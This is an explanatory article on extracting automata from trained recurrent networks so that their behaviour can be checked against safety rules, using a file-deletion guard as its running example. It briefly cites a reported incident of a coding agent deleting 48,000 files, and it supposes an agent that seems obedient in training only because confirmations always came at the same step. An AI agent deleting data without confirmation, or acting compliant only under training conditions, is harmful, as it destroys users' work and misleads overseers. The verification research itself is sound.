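# Extracting automata from trained neural networks as checkable specifications of their behaviour

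## What is an automaton, and how can it describe a trained network?

An automaton is an abstract machine that reads a sequence of symbols one at a time and moves between a set of states as it reads. Computer scientists use automata to describe communication protocols, controllers and other systems whose next step depends on what has happened so far. Automaton extraction means building an automaton that imitates a trained neural network. A network stores what it has learned in thousands or billions of numbers, which nobody can read as a list of rules. An algorithm can search a small automaton completely and report whether it ever does something forbidden.

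The problem of reconstructing an unknown machine from its responses goes back to a 1956 paper by Edward Moore, according to *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999). Researchers were extracting automata from neural networks in the early 1990s, at first to understand the networks and later also to check them against rules, including safety rules.

### A rule about deletion

Suppose a network guards file deletion in a software agent. It reads events one at a time: c when the user confirms, d when the agent asks to delete something, and o for anything else. At each d, the network either allows or refuses the deletion. It should allow a d only if there has been a c since the previous d, so each confirmation permits at most one deletion. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, about an alleged accident with the coding agent Claude Code, illustrates the kind of problem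 such a rule is meant to prevent. A real system must also decide whether a reply like "sure, I suppose" counts as a c or an o, and it can get that wrong too. This example takes the letters as given.

The set {c, d, o} is an alphabet, meaning a finite, nonempty set of symbols. A word is a finite sequence of symbols, such as "ocd" or "cdd". The empty word, which has no symbols, also counts. A language is any set of words. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) uses these definitions to treat a sequence-classifying network as a language, the set of words it classifies as positive. The guard's language is the set of words in which it allows every deletion. The word "ooo" belongs to this language because it contains no deletions, and "cd" belongs if the guard allows its one deletion.

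A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, consists of an alphabet, a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. The DFA processes a word by starting in the initial state and following one transition per symbol. It accepts the word if it ends in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the words in it.

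A DFA can express the deletion rule with three states: U (unconfirmed), C (confirmed) and V (violated). U is the initial state, and U and C are accepting. From U, c leads to C, o leads back to U, and d leads to V because the deletion was not confirmed. From C, d leads to U because the deletion uses up the confirmation, while c and o lead back to C. From V, all three letters lead back to V because nothing later can undo a forbidden deletion. On "ccdd" the machine passes through C, C, U and V, so two confirmations in a row permit only one deletion. This is a specification automaton because it was written from the rule alone, without looking at any network.

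### When two histories count as the same

The rule needs exactly three states, which follows from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957. Two histories are equivalent if, whatever letters one appends to both, the results are either both in the language or both outside it. The histories "c" and "occo" are equivalent under the deletion rule because each allows one more deletion. The empty word and "cd" are also equivalent. The empty word and "c" are not, because appending d to the empty word breaks the rule, while appending it to "c" does not.

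Equivalence sorts all possible histories into classes. By the theorem, a language is regular if and only if the number of classes is finite, and that number is then the number of states in the smallest DFA for the language. Each state of that DFA therefore keeps only the information about the past that can still affect the outcome.

The number of classes can become infinite if the rule changes slightly. Suppose users could save up confirmations, so that the agent may delete as long as deletions never outnumber confirmations. Then "c", "cc", "ccc" and so on all fall into different classes. For example, "ddddd" is allowed after five confirmations but not after four. No DFA can keep this count, because the count has no upper limit and a DFA has finitely many states.

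A Moore machine is a DFA whose states carry arbitrary output labels instead of just accept or reject. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) uses Moore machines to describe networks that choose actions. The machine receives an observation, moves to its next state and outputs the action attached to that state. For the deletion guard, the labels might be "allow", "refuse" and "nothing to decide". Under the yes-or-no definition, a single refusal puts a word outside the guard's language, whatever the guard answers later. A check on the language would therefore miss a guard that refused the first deletion in "dd" but allowed the second, even though the second was also unconfirmed. A Moore machine records both answers.

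### A network as a machine with too many states

A recurrent network has nearly the same structure as a DFA. Its hidden state is a vector of k numbers that starts at a fixed value h₀. A function f computes the next vector from the current vector and the incoming symbol, and a function g maps each vector to accept (1) or reject (0). In the notation of Khmelnitsky and colleagues, the network is the tuple (k, f, h₀, g), and its language is the set of words that lead from h₀ to a vector where g equals 1. For the deletion guard, one extra bit has to record whether the network has refused anything so far. The network is deterministic, so the same word always leads to the same vector.

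A recurrent network, unlike a finite automaton, may have infinitely many states. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes such a network as a deterministic, though possibly infinite, state machine, and Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), call it an "(infinite) automaton". On actual hardware the number of states is finite, but a hidden state of 100 32-bit numbers still has up to 2³²⁰⁰ possible values. If the network could compute with exact numbers, no general algorithm could decide even whether a given recurrent network accepts any word at all.

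The Myhill–Nerode idea explains why extraction can still work. If two words lead to the same vector, the network gives the same answer for both whatever letters follow, because its later answers depend only on that vector and those letters. But two quite different vectors may also lead to the same answers for every continuation. A network can therefore pass through millions of vectors while its language has only three classes, and a DFA with three states then describes its behaviour exactly.

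Some trained networks are like this. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks on the streaming parity task, in which the network reads zeros and ones and must output 1 whenever the number of ones so far is odd. A machine with two states solves this task by switching state on each 1 and keeping its state on each 0. They trained one network of 100 units on every sequence of up to ten digits and followed its hidden vectors. At first the vectors spread out into a tree, with a separate state for each sequence. Then, about when the error on the training data reached zero, these states began to merge until the set of states was finite. At that point the network became correct on sequences far longer than any in training, and they tested lengths up to 10,000.

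The merging followed the Myhill–Nerode pattern, since all 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged agreed on all possible future outputs. But many equivalent pairs stayed separate, so the finished network had far more than two states. A standard minimisation algorithm reduced them to the expected two.

Parity is a toy problem, and the result depended on the training conditions. With too little data or initial weights that were too large, the network still fitted its training examples perfectly, but its states formed a tree instead of a small automaton, and it did no better than chance on sequences of length 100. Perfect training performance therefore doesn't show that a network contains a small automaton. Van Rossem and Saxe got similar results on tasks they generated from random automata, which makes it less likely that parity is a special case.

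### Running two automata side by side

Suppose an automaton extracted from the deletion guard has three states: N (no confirmation yet), A (allow everything) and X (has refused). It starts in N, where o changes nothing, d leads to X, and c leads to A. Once in A or X, it stays there. N and A are accepting. After the first confirmation, this automaton therefore allows every deletion.

Model checking tests algorithmically whether every behaviour of a model satisfies a property. For two DFAs, it uses the product construction, which runs both machines on the same letters at the same time. Each state of the combined machine is a pair of states, one from each DFA, and each letter updates both according to their own transitions. Peled and colleagues pair the model of a system with an automaton for the disallowed behaviours. Any sequence that both accept is a counterexample, and if there is none,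 the model satisfies the property. In the deletion example, the disallowed words are those that end in state V, so the check searches for a reachable pair that combines V with an accepting state of the extracted automaton.

The search begins at (N, U). From there, c leads to (A, C), d leads to (X, V), and o leads back to (N, U). The pair (X, V) is harmless despite the V, because X means that the extracted automaton has refused the deletion. From (A, C), d leads to (A, U), because the deletion was legitimate and used up the confirmation. Another d leads to (A, V), where the extracted automaton has allowed a deletion that the rule forbids. The word that led there is "cdd", and no shorter violation exists, because the search tries all shorter words first.

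Two machines with three states each form at most nine pairs of states, and only five are reachable here, so a finite search can cover infinitely many words. If the search had run out of new pairs without reaching a bad one, the rule would hold for the extracted automaton on words of every length.

This result applies only to the extracted automaton, so the next step is to run the network itself on "cdd", which researchers call a membership query. If the network accepts both deletions, the violation is real. If it rejects either one, the counterexample is spurious, meaning that the automaton misdescribes the network, and "cdd" can be used to correct it. Khmelnitsky and colleagues alternate between these steps, checking each provisional automaton against the rule and feeding spurious counterexamples back into the extraction.

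They tried this on seven networks trained to recognise chains of contact between people, as in contact tracing. Their specification ignored when people met and required only that neighbours in a chain had met at some point. The networks averaged 99% accuracy on test data, but the method found a violation in each of them with a chain of only two people. The valid chains in the data had between five and fifteen people, so the accuracy figure did not reflect these failures, which is a good reason to search for them.

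The check tests only whether the network's language lies inside the specification's language, so a guard that refused every deletion would pass. Finding wrongful refusals requires a check in the other direction, using a list of words that the network must accept. One advantage of the one-sided check is that the specification can be simpler than the task. For example, valid XML documents do not form a regular language, as Khmelnitsky and colleagues point out, but for a fixed set of tags, a DFA can check that every opening tag has some matching closing tag after it.

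### The two links behind a guarantee

Write R for the network, H for the extracted automaton and A for the specification automaton, and L( ) for the language of each. A guarantee that the network obeys the rule rests on two links:

L(R) ⊆ L(H) and L(H) ⊆ L(A), therefore L(R) ⊆ L(A).

The product search completely settles whether the extracted automaton H satisfies the rule. Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that H matches the network. Whoever builds H usually has only finitely many observations of the network, and a guard might follow the rule except after forty o's in a row. Weiss and colleagues refine two different automata for one network until the two agree, but warn that this does not guarantee that the network agrees with them. Random testing can support a statistical claim that H matches the network on words drawn from a chosen distribution, which is weaker than a claim about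 all words.

The link does not require H to be an exact copy of the network. If H accepts words that the network rejects, the result is some spurious counterexamples. If H rejects words that the network accepts, the search will miss any real violations among them. Finding a fault is also much easier to justify than finding none. Once the network itself has allowed both deletions in "cdd", the fault is established however crude H was, whereas a clean result can be trusted only as far as both links can.

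### From description to specification

An extracted automaton describes what a network does, while a specification describes what it should do. Both may be DFAs over the same alphabet, so the diagram alone doesn't show which is which. People can turn an extracted automaton into a specification by reviewing it. Programmers tend to avoid writing formal specifications because it is slow work, so Ammons, Bodík and Larus applied this approach to ordinary programs in *Mining Specifications* (2002). Their tool recorded how running programs used a software interface, inferred an automaton from the frequent patterns, and removed the rarely used transitions. A person then inspected the result before it served as a specification for finding bugs in other runs.

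The method assumes, as the project's web page, *Specification Mining*, puts it, that "Common behavior is correct behavior." This assumption is risky for a trained network. If the guard has learned to treat one confirmation as permission for everything, that fault is common behaviour and will enter the specification unless the reviewer catches it. Removing rare transitions is also a mistake when describing a network for a safety check, because it could remove a rare unconfirmed deletion, which is exactly what the check is meant to find.

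A reviewer has a fair chance of finding the mistake in a machine as small as the extracted one above. The transition to question is the one on d from A back to A. If the reviewer redirects it to N, so that a deletion uses up the confirmation, the result is the specification automaton with different state names (N is U, A is C and X is V). The corrected automaton no longer has to match the network it came from. Where they differ, the network is wrong, and the same automaton can be used to check the next version after retraining. Without that review the check would be circular, because an extracted automaton always satisfies a rule copied from itself.

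## How is an automaton read off a network's internal states?

The oldest extraction methods sort the network's hidden vectors into a finite number of regions and turn each region into one state of an automaton. This can work because training often moves equivalent vectors closer together, as it did in the parity networks of van Rossem and Saxe. The methods differ mainly in where they put the borders between regions.

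### One state per region

A partition function p assigns every hidden vector to a numbered region. Extraction begins at the initial vector h₀, whose region becomes the initial state. From that vector, the algorithm feeds the network each letter of the alphabet and notes which region the resulting vector falls in. If the region is new, it becomes a new state, which is accepting if the network accepts at that vector, and the algorithm keeps the vector to explore from later. If the region already has a state, the algorithm draws an arrow to that state and discards the vector. It explores the kept vectors in the order it found them, as a breadth-first search, and stops when every state has one outgoing arrow per letter.

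With finitely many regions the search must end, and the result is always a DFA. It is the right DFA if any two reachable vectors h and h′ in the same region satisfy

g(h) = g(h′) and p(f(h, a)) = p(f(h′, a)) for every letter a.

The condition is that the network gives the same answer at both vectors and that each letter takes both to the same region. The search never tests this, because it follows only the first vector to reach each region.

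Suppose that, after three confirmations in a row, the deletion guard wrongly allows every later deletion, and that the vectors for "c", "cc" and "ccc" lie close together in one region. The search first reaches this region with "c". When it tries another c, it lands in the same region, draws a loop and discards the vector for "cc", so it never computes the vector for "ccc". The extracted automaton then accepts exactly the words that the deletion rule allows, and it passes the product check. But the network still allows both deletions in "cccdd". Conversely, if the first vector in a region comes from a faulty history, the automaton extends the fault to histories that the network handles correctly.

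### Equal intervals

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, divided the output range of each neuron into q equal intervals, so a network of N neurons has a grid of q^N regions. In their worked example, two neurons and q = 3 give nine regions, and the search reaches six of them. Minimisation then reduces the resulting six-state machine to the smallest DFA that accepts the same language, which is all strings without three 0s in a row.

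Different values of q can produce different automata from one network. Omlin and Giles therefore tried values from 2 to 10 and recommended the smallest q whose automaton classifies every training string correctly. They tested this rule on eight-neuron networks trained on strings labelled by a random ten-state DFA. With 1,000 training strings, the networks misclassified 4.59% of random strings of length 1,000 on average, because their internal states became unstable on long inputs. The recommended automata misclassified 0.02%.

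This result is excellent for anyone trying to recover the original language but worrying for anyone trying to check the network, because the automaton left out nearly all of the errors the network actually made on long strings. A safety check needs an automaton that is faithful to the network, but choosing one by its fit to the training labels favours accuracy on the task instead.

The number of regions also grows far too fast as neurons are added. With two intervals per neuron, eight neurons make 256 regions and fifty make 2⁵⁰, about a million billion. Weiss and colleagues tried the method with q = 2 on networks with hidden sizes from 50 to 500, again trained on random ten-state DFAs. They got no complete automaton within 1,000 seconds. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states, and hardly any word of length 1,000 had a complete path through them. On the words that did, the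 automata often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that this figure overstates the method's accuracy, since with so many regions each vector may have had a region to itself. In separate 50-second runs on their 500-unit networks, the partial automata covered no test words of length 10.

### Clusters

Unlike a grid, the k-means algorithm divides the space according to where the sampled vectors lie. It starts with k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats these last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each cluster then becomes a state of the automaton.

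*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) uses a version of this method as a baseline. A majority vote among the vectors in a cluster decides whether the corresponding state accepts and which state each letter leads to. Voting uses more evidence than a single sample, but it discards rare behaviour.

With k = 20, the baseline found the correct DFA for six of the seven Tomita languages, which are small regular languages over two letters that researchers have long used as a benchmark. The strings in the remaining language consist of a block of b's, then a's, then b's, then a's, and any block may be empty. For that language, k-means produced a single state, and its accuracy was 57%, close to chance.

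Weiss and colleagues gave k-means a harder test, with up to 100 clusters. Two of their networks had learned to recognise balanced parentheses with ordinary letters scattered among them, which a DFA can do only up to a fixed nesting depth. K-means did not recover the language correctly to any depth. The automata it extracted only resembled nesting to depth 3, and they accepted some unbalanced sequences. From a network trained on simple email addresses, k-means extracted an automaton that rejected every word. Such an automaton passes the one-sided check, so a failed extraction can be mistaken for a safe network.

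### Merging the states of a tree

Merrill and Tsilivis proposed a method that doesn't need the number of states in advance. It starts from a prefix tree, an automaton with one state for each distinct prefix of the sampled words. The word "ab", for example, contributes states for the empty word, "a" and "ab". The network labels each state as accepting or rejecting, and the algorithm stores the corresponding hidden vector. It then merges two states if they have the same label and the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeds 1 − κ, where κ is a small tolerance. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Merging creates loops, which let the automaton classify words outside the sample.

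There is a theoretical reason for the similarity test. The units in these networks output values between −1 and 1, and training tends to push them towards the two extremes. If every unit sat exactly at an extreme, a network with d units would have finitely many possible vectors, and two different ones would have a cosine similarity of at most 1 − 2/d, which is 0.98 for 100 units. Merrill and Tsilivis set κ to 0.01, which requires a similarity above 0.99 and would keep all such vectors apart. Real networks only approach the extremes, so the argument supports the method but does not prove the result.

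With 300 sampled strings, the method found the correct DFA for the first six Tomita languages in every run. For the seventh, it succeeded in three runs out of five and averaged 99.6% accuracy. The results depended heavily on κ. For the second language, which consists of repetitions of "ab", κ = 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty word. A very strict setting gave a correct automaton with many redundant states, and minimisation reduced it to two states. Merging too little is therefore safer than merging too much, because minimisation can remove duplicate states but cannot restore lost distinctions.

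Extraction also became easier when training continued after the network had stopped making errors on its test data. For the sixth language, Merrill and Tsilivis compared the same network after 2 and after 20 passes through the training data. Both versions scored 100%, but extracting a correct automaton from the later one required far fewer sampled strings. Their explanation is that training kept compressing the internal states after the errors had disappeared.

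### Splitting where two vectors conflict

It is also possible to work in the opposite direction, starting with the whole space as one region and splitting it only when there is a reason. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, split a region when it contains two vectors h₁ and h₂ that the network treats differently. They find such pairs by comparing the regions with a candidate automaton from a query-based algorithm. The border is the flat surface halfway between the two vectors:

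z · (h − m) = 0, where z = h₂ − h₁ and m = (h₁ + h₂)/2.

A flat border puts each vector h on the side of h₁ or h₂, whichever is nearer. This takes a few arithmetic operations, whereas Weiss and colleagues trained a small classifier for each split. On the first Tomita language, extraction from one network took 0.23 seconds with flat borders and 2.18 seconds with trained classifiers, though on many other languages both versions reached the ten-second limit. The drawback is that only two vectors determine the border for the whole region.

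Wickramasinghe and colleagues tried the method on 27 small regular languages with networks of 16 units. They compared each automaton with its network on every word up to length 15, or up to length 10 for three-letter alphabets. For LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they store, 25 of the 27 automata agreed with their networks on 100% of words, to the nearest percent.

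One of these successes involved an LSTM that had learned its task poorly. It was trained to accept strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, but was right on only 83% of strings. The extracted automaton was also right on 83%, and it matched the network's answers, including the mistakes. A safety check needs an automaton that preserves those mistakes, so the cleaned-up ones of Omlin and Giles would have been less useful.

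The worst failure came on the language of strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. This rule takes one line to write, but any DFA for it needs 32 states because it has to remember the last five symbols. Extraction has to find all of those states. When time ran out, the method had an automaton with 28 states that agreed with the network on 68% of words, although the network was 99% accurate.

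### Transducers for real words

Nearly all of these tests used artificial languages, but *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) applied clustering to real linguistic data. A finite-state transducer is an automaton that also writes output as it reads, so it can turn "run" plus a marker for the third person singular into "runs". A deletion guard that outputs "allow" or "refuse" for every event is also a transducer.

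They wanted to build good transducers, which can take an expert about forty hours by hand, and they trained their networks with extraction in mind. They chose a simple recurrent network over an LSTM and had it predict the output for each symbol. They also added a penalty that discourages the network from magnifying small differences between hidden vectors, which makes its states more likely to form separate groups. After training, they ran the network on the training words and on artificial words, clustered the hidden vectors with k-means, and kept the most common transition for each cluster and symbol. They split a cluster when it had several frequent but conflicting transitions for the same symbol, and dropped conflicting transitions that fell below a frequency threshold.

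On word inflection, the extracted transducers often did about as well as hand-built ones. For Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, both the extracted transducer and the expert's got 86.5% of test words right, but the extracted one had 280 states to the expert's 30. The method did much worse at converting spelling to pronunciation, with accuracies from 6% for Korean to 60% for Romanian. The network reads from left to right, but a letter's sound can depend on the letters after it, as with the c in "cat" and "cent".

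These percentages measure success on the task. Ginn and colleagues did not report how often a transducer agreed with the network it came from, so the results show that hidden states can yield a useful transducer for messy data, but not how faithfully it describes the network. Their training penalty may matter more for safety than the scores do, because a developer who plans to check a network later can train it from the start to have states that are easy to extract.

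### Learned codes for control policies

A network that plays a video game takes images as input, so there is no ready-made alphabet for the automaton. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) learned both the symbols and the states using autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short code and then reconstruct the input from that code. Each unit of the code could only be −1, 0 or 1. One autoencoder compressed the features that the policy extracts from each image, and another compressed the policy's hidden state.

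The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained policy and record its image features and hidden vectors.
2. Train the two autoencoders to reproduce these recordings.
3. Insert them into the policy, so that all information about the image and the past has to pass through the discrete codes. If performance drops, train the combined network further to match the original policy's action probabilities.
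4. Run the combined network, list every code that occurs, and record which state code follows each pair of state code and image code. Together with the chosen actions, this table is a Moore machine, which a standard algorithm can then minimise.

A code of 64 units has 3⁶⁴ possible values, but only a tiny fraction occur. For the game Pong, Koul and colleagues found between 373 and 383 states before minimisation and three or four after it, and the minimised machine still achieved the perfect score of 21. They also tested the method on a Tomita language for which they knew the correct machine. A code of 16 units produced that four-state machine, while a code of eight units lost some information and produced a less accurate machine with 115 states. A code that is too small can therefore make the automaton larger, because some of its states reflect coding errors.

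Policies with discrete codes scored lower than the originals on two Atari games. Scores fell from 773 to between 377 and 423 on Breakout, and from 1,820 to between 1,040 and 1,430 on Space Invaders. Koul and colleagues traced the lower scores to rare situations that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. An autoencoder trained to minimise its average error gives little weight to rare situations, even important ones. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, but the policy with discrete codes never did, so the game timed out.

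These machines have two further limitations for safety checks. The extra training in step 3 changes the network, so the machine describes a modified policy rather than the original. The learned image codes also have no built-in meaning, so someone has to establish which codes correspond to a confirmation before anyone can check a rule about confirmations and deletions.

### Policies that did not need to see the screen

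Koul, Fern and two other colleagues studied these machines further in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. They used deterministic versions of seven Atari games, where the same actions always lead to the same game, and three control tasks with some randomness: Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm), CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft). They looked for decision points, the states where the next state depends on what the policy observes, instead of relying on the minimal machine.

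They then tested whether each decision mattered by pruning one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and sending the policy down the most common branch instead. If the score stayed within a set tolerance, they left the branch out. The table gives their results for the larger of the two code sizes they tried on each task.

| Task | States before minimisation | States after minimisation | Score before | Score after minimisation | Decision points left after pruning | Score after pruning |
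|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 630 | 4 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,097 | 14 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Breakout | 1,659 | 11 | 404 | 404 | 0 | 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 9 | 3,060 | 3,060 | 0 | 3,080 |
| Pong | 384 | 4 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 2,244 | 17 | 2,580 | 2,580 | 0 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 11 | 1,820 | 1,820 | 0 | 1,820 |
| Acrobot | 42 | 3 | −77.1 | −86 | 2 | −79.9 |
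| CartPole | 8 | 3 | 500 | 500 | 2 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 | 19 | 204.9 | 147 | 230 | 197.3 |

All seven Atari policies ended up with no decision points. A fixed sequence of actions that did not depend on the screen could replace each policy with no loss of score. The same was true of policies from a second, stronger training algorithm.

The machine extracted from the Pong policy had one decision point, which it reached once per round, and the choice there depended on the area around the ball and the tips of the paddles. The ball started from a very slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and the policy had learned a separate routine for each. Either routine would have won every round, but the decision point could be misread as a player watching the ball. The researchers compare this to a driver who picks between two equally good routes according to whether the temperature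 is an odd or an even number.

Koul and colleagues had earlier described their Pong policy in the opposite way, as reacting only to the current image and needing no memory. Both descriptions can fit the same recordings, because in a deterministic game the time step determines the image. A policy that follows the clock and one that follows the screen produce the same recordings, so a machine built from them can't show which policy the network uses. The same could happen with a deletion agent. If the user in its training environment always confirmed at step 12, an agent that always deleted at step 13 would look perfectly obedient. The difference would show only in runs where the user confirmed late or not at all.

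Pruning is unsuitable before a safety check because it preserves the score but not the behaviour. Removing rare transitions in specification mining has the same problem.

### What minimisation hides

The same researchers argue that a minimal machine is a poor starting point for understanding a policy. Minimisation merges states whenever their future outputs agree, even if the states represent very different situations. In the minimal machine for Ms. Pac-Man, one state covered a moment early in the game, one with a ghost close by, one with no threat, and one near the end when few rewards were left. The minimal Pong machine merged the one real decision point with unrelated states, so nobody could have found the odd and even rounds in it. The researchers therefore kept the large machine and simplified only its drawing, for instance by replacing a long unbranched chain of states with a single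 arrow.

This objection matters more to a human reviewer than to a model checker. Two machines that behave identically satisfy the same rules about their behaviour, and the smaller one is quicker to search. But a reviewer needs to know what a state stands for to decide whether an arrow is a mistake. Adding some of that meaning to the output labels before minimising preserves it. If every state of the deletion guard carries the label "confirmed" or "unconfirmed" as well as its action, minimisation cannot merge a confirmed state with an unconfirmed one.

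Lunar Lander raises a more serious problem, because minimisation changed the machine's behaviour there. The score fell from 204.9 to 147 with the larger codes and from 180.4 to 165 with the smaller ones. A likely cause is the gaps in the transition table, which contains only combinations of state and observation that occurred in the recorded runs. The minimisation algorithm, which dates from a 1959 paper on incompletely specified machines, may fill these gaps in whatever way saves the most states. This has no effect in a deterministic game, where every run is the same, but each landing in Lunar Lander starts differently, so combinations missing from the table will come up often. A checker that analysed such a machine would be verifying behaviour that came from the minimisation algorithm rather than the network.

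The approach produced readable machines for the two simpler control tasks. The pruned CartPole machine pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right. The Lunar Lander machine kept 184 decision points with the smaller codes and 230 with the larger ones, so the policy depended on its observations. However, the researchers could not describe this machine concisely.

The method failed on randomised versions of the Atari games. Different runs of the same policy passed through largely separate sets of states, so each new run added states instead of confirming old ones. The researchers suggest that their codes may be too crude to show when two situations are the same, or that the policies may consist of a large number of memorised action sequences, with each new observation triggering the closest stored pattern. Better codes would help in the first case. In the second,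 there is no small machine to find, and the policy would have to be trained differently.

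## How is an automaton learned by questioning a network?

An algorithm can also learn an automaton from a network's answers instead of its hidden vectors. In active learning, the algorithm picks a word, runs the network on it, records whether the network accepts, and uses the result to choose the next words to try. Passive learning works from a fixed list of labelled words, such as the network's training data. Finding the smallest DFA that fits such a list is NP-complete (Mayr, 2019, *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*), so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The training data may also be unavailable, and it records what the network should have learned, which may differ from what it did learn.

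### The observation table

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, the best-known active learning algorithm. L* uses membership queries, which ask whether a given word is in the language, and equivalence queries, which ask whether a proposed DFA is right about every word. If the DFA is not, the answer must include a counterexample, a word on which the DFA is wrong.

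L* records the membership answers in an observation table, with a prefix for each row and a suffix for each column. The cell for prefix s and suffix e contains 1 if the word se is in the language and 0 if not. The upper rows are for the access words, each of which leads to a state of the automaton. The lower rows are for every one-letter extension of an access word.

The table is a finite version of the Myhill–Nerode test. Two beginnings with different rows must lead to different states, because the ending in some column separates them. Two beginnings with equal rows may be equivalent, or the table may still lack an ending that separates them.

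L* can build a DFA once the table is closed and consistent:

- In a closed table, every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. Each letter then leads from a known state to a known state. If a lower row is new, L* moves its word to the upper part and adds that word's one-letter extensions below.
- In a consistent table, two access words with equal rows still have equal rows after the same letter has been added to both. Each letter then leads from a state to only one other state. If s and t have equal rows but sa and ta differ in the column for e, L* adds a column for the ending ae, which separates s from t.

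Each distinct row in the upper part then becomes a state. The row of the empty word is the initial state, and a state accepts if its row has a 1 in the column for the empty ending. The letter a leads from the row of s to the row of sa. L* submits this DFA as its hypothesis in an equivalence query. If the query returns a counterexample, L* adds it and all its prefixes to the access words, fills in the new cells and continues.

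### Learning the deletion rule

Suppose the deletion guard follows its rule exactly. L* starts with the empty word, written ε, as its only access word and only column. The lower part contains c, d and o. The guard accepts ε, c and o but rejects d, so the row of d is new and L* moves d to the upper part. The extensions dc, dd and do all get a 0, because a violation is permanent.

The table is now closed and consistent, and it gives a hypothesis with two states. The letters c and o keep the DFA in the accepting state, d moves it to the rejecting state, and no letter leads back. This DFA rejects every word that contains d.

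The word "cd" is a counterexample, because the guard accepts it. L* adds c and cd to the access words, which makes the table inconsistent: ε and c both have a 1 in the only column, but adding d to them gives "d", with a 0, and "cd", with a 1. L* therefore adds a column for the ending d. The finished table has thirteen rows, but only three of them are distinct:

| Access words | Extensions with the same row | Ending ε | Ending d | State of the rule |
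|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε, cd | o, cdo | 1 | 0 | U (unconfirmed) |
| c | cc, co, cdc | 1 | 1 | C (confirmed) |
| d | dc, dd, do, cdd | 0 | 0 | V (violated) |

The table also gives the transitions. For instance, d leads from the row of c to the row of cd, which is the same as the row of ε, so the deletion has used up the confirmation. L* has recovered the specification automaton by running the guard on 22 different words, none longer than four letters.

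The hypothesis has at most as many states as there are Myhill–Nerode classes, since strings with different rows belong to different classes. Each counterexample adds at least one state. If the smallest correct DFA has n states, L* therefore needs at most n − 1 counterexamples. Its running time is polynomial in n, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample.

L* depends on being given counterexamples. The faulty guard, for example, allows every deletion after three confirmations in a row. None of the 22 words contains "ccc", so L* gets the same answers from this guard as before and proposes the same DFA, which is the correct rule. The smallest DFA for the faulty guard has six states, and L* will find them only if an equivalence query returns a word like "cccdd".

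Running the network once answers a membership query. An equivalence query is much harder to answer, because it concerns infinitely many words and the network provides no finite list of states to compare with the hypothesis. The extraction methods below all use L* and differ in how they search for counterexamples. *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) observes that they would all return the same model if they found every counterexample.

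### Comparing two imperfect automata

Weiss and colleagues use the network's hidden vectors to search for counterexamples. They divide the vectors into regions, as Omlin and Giles did, to build a second automaton alongside the hypothesis from L*. Two automata that both match the network must accept the same words, so if they differ on a word, one of them misclassifies it, and running the network on that word shows which.

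The comparison explores both automata in parallel, starting from the network's initial vector and the hypothesis's initial state and feeding the same letters to both. Each step records the region containing the new vector and the state the hypothesis has reached. Every hypothesis from L* is a minimal DFA, with no two equivalent states, so each region should correspond to exactly one state of the hypothesis. Several regions may share a state, because the automaton built from the regions need not be minimal.

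A classification conflict occurs when the network accepts at a vector but the hypothesis rejects at the corresponding state, or vice versa. The word that led to that vector is a counterexample. The two-state hypothesis above produces such a conflict if the exploration reaches "cd".

A clustering conflict occurs when one region corresponds to two different states. For example, the faulty guard allows anything after "ccc" and after "cccd", so the vectors for these two words could well lie in the same region. But the three-state hypothesis is in state C after "ccc" and in state U after "cccd". Because the hypothesis is minimal, some ending must be accepted from one of these states and rejected from the other, and d is such an ending. The algorithm adds d to both words and runs the network on the results, "cccd" and "cccdd". The network accepts both, but the hypothesis rejects "cccdd", so the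 algorithm returns that word to L* as a counterexample.

If the network had rejected "cccdd", the hypothesis would have been right about both words. The region would have been too coarse, because it contained two vectors that the network treats differently, and the algorithm would have split it and explored again.

Weiss and colleagues make the split with a support vector machine, a classifier that places the border between two groups of points as far as possible from both. Their version allows curved borders and separates the vector that caused the conflict from the vectors that reached the region earlier. Each such split adds exactly one region, however long the vectors are, so the number of regions doesn't explode as it does with a grid. If the classifier fails to separate all the vectors at once, later conflicts can trigger further splits.

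When several counterexamples are available, the algorithm returns the shortest. Long ones often made the hypothesis much larger without making it much better at predicting the network's outputs on other inputs.

### What agreement guarantees

The algorithm runs the network on each word before returning it as a counterexample, so every counterexample is real. Every state of the extracted automaton therefore reflects an actual difference in the network's behaviour. A bad partition of the hidden vectors can waste time, but it cannot add spurious states, as it can in methods that use the partition's regions as states.

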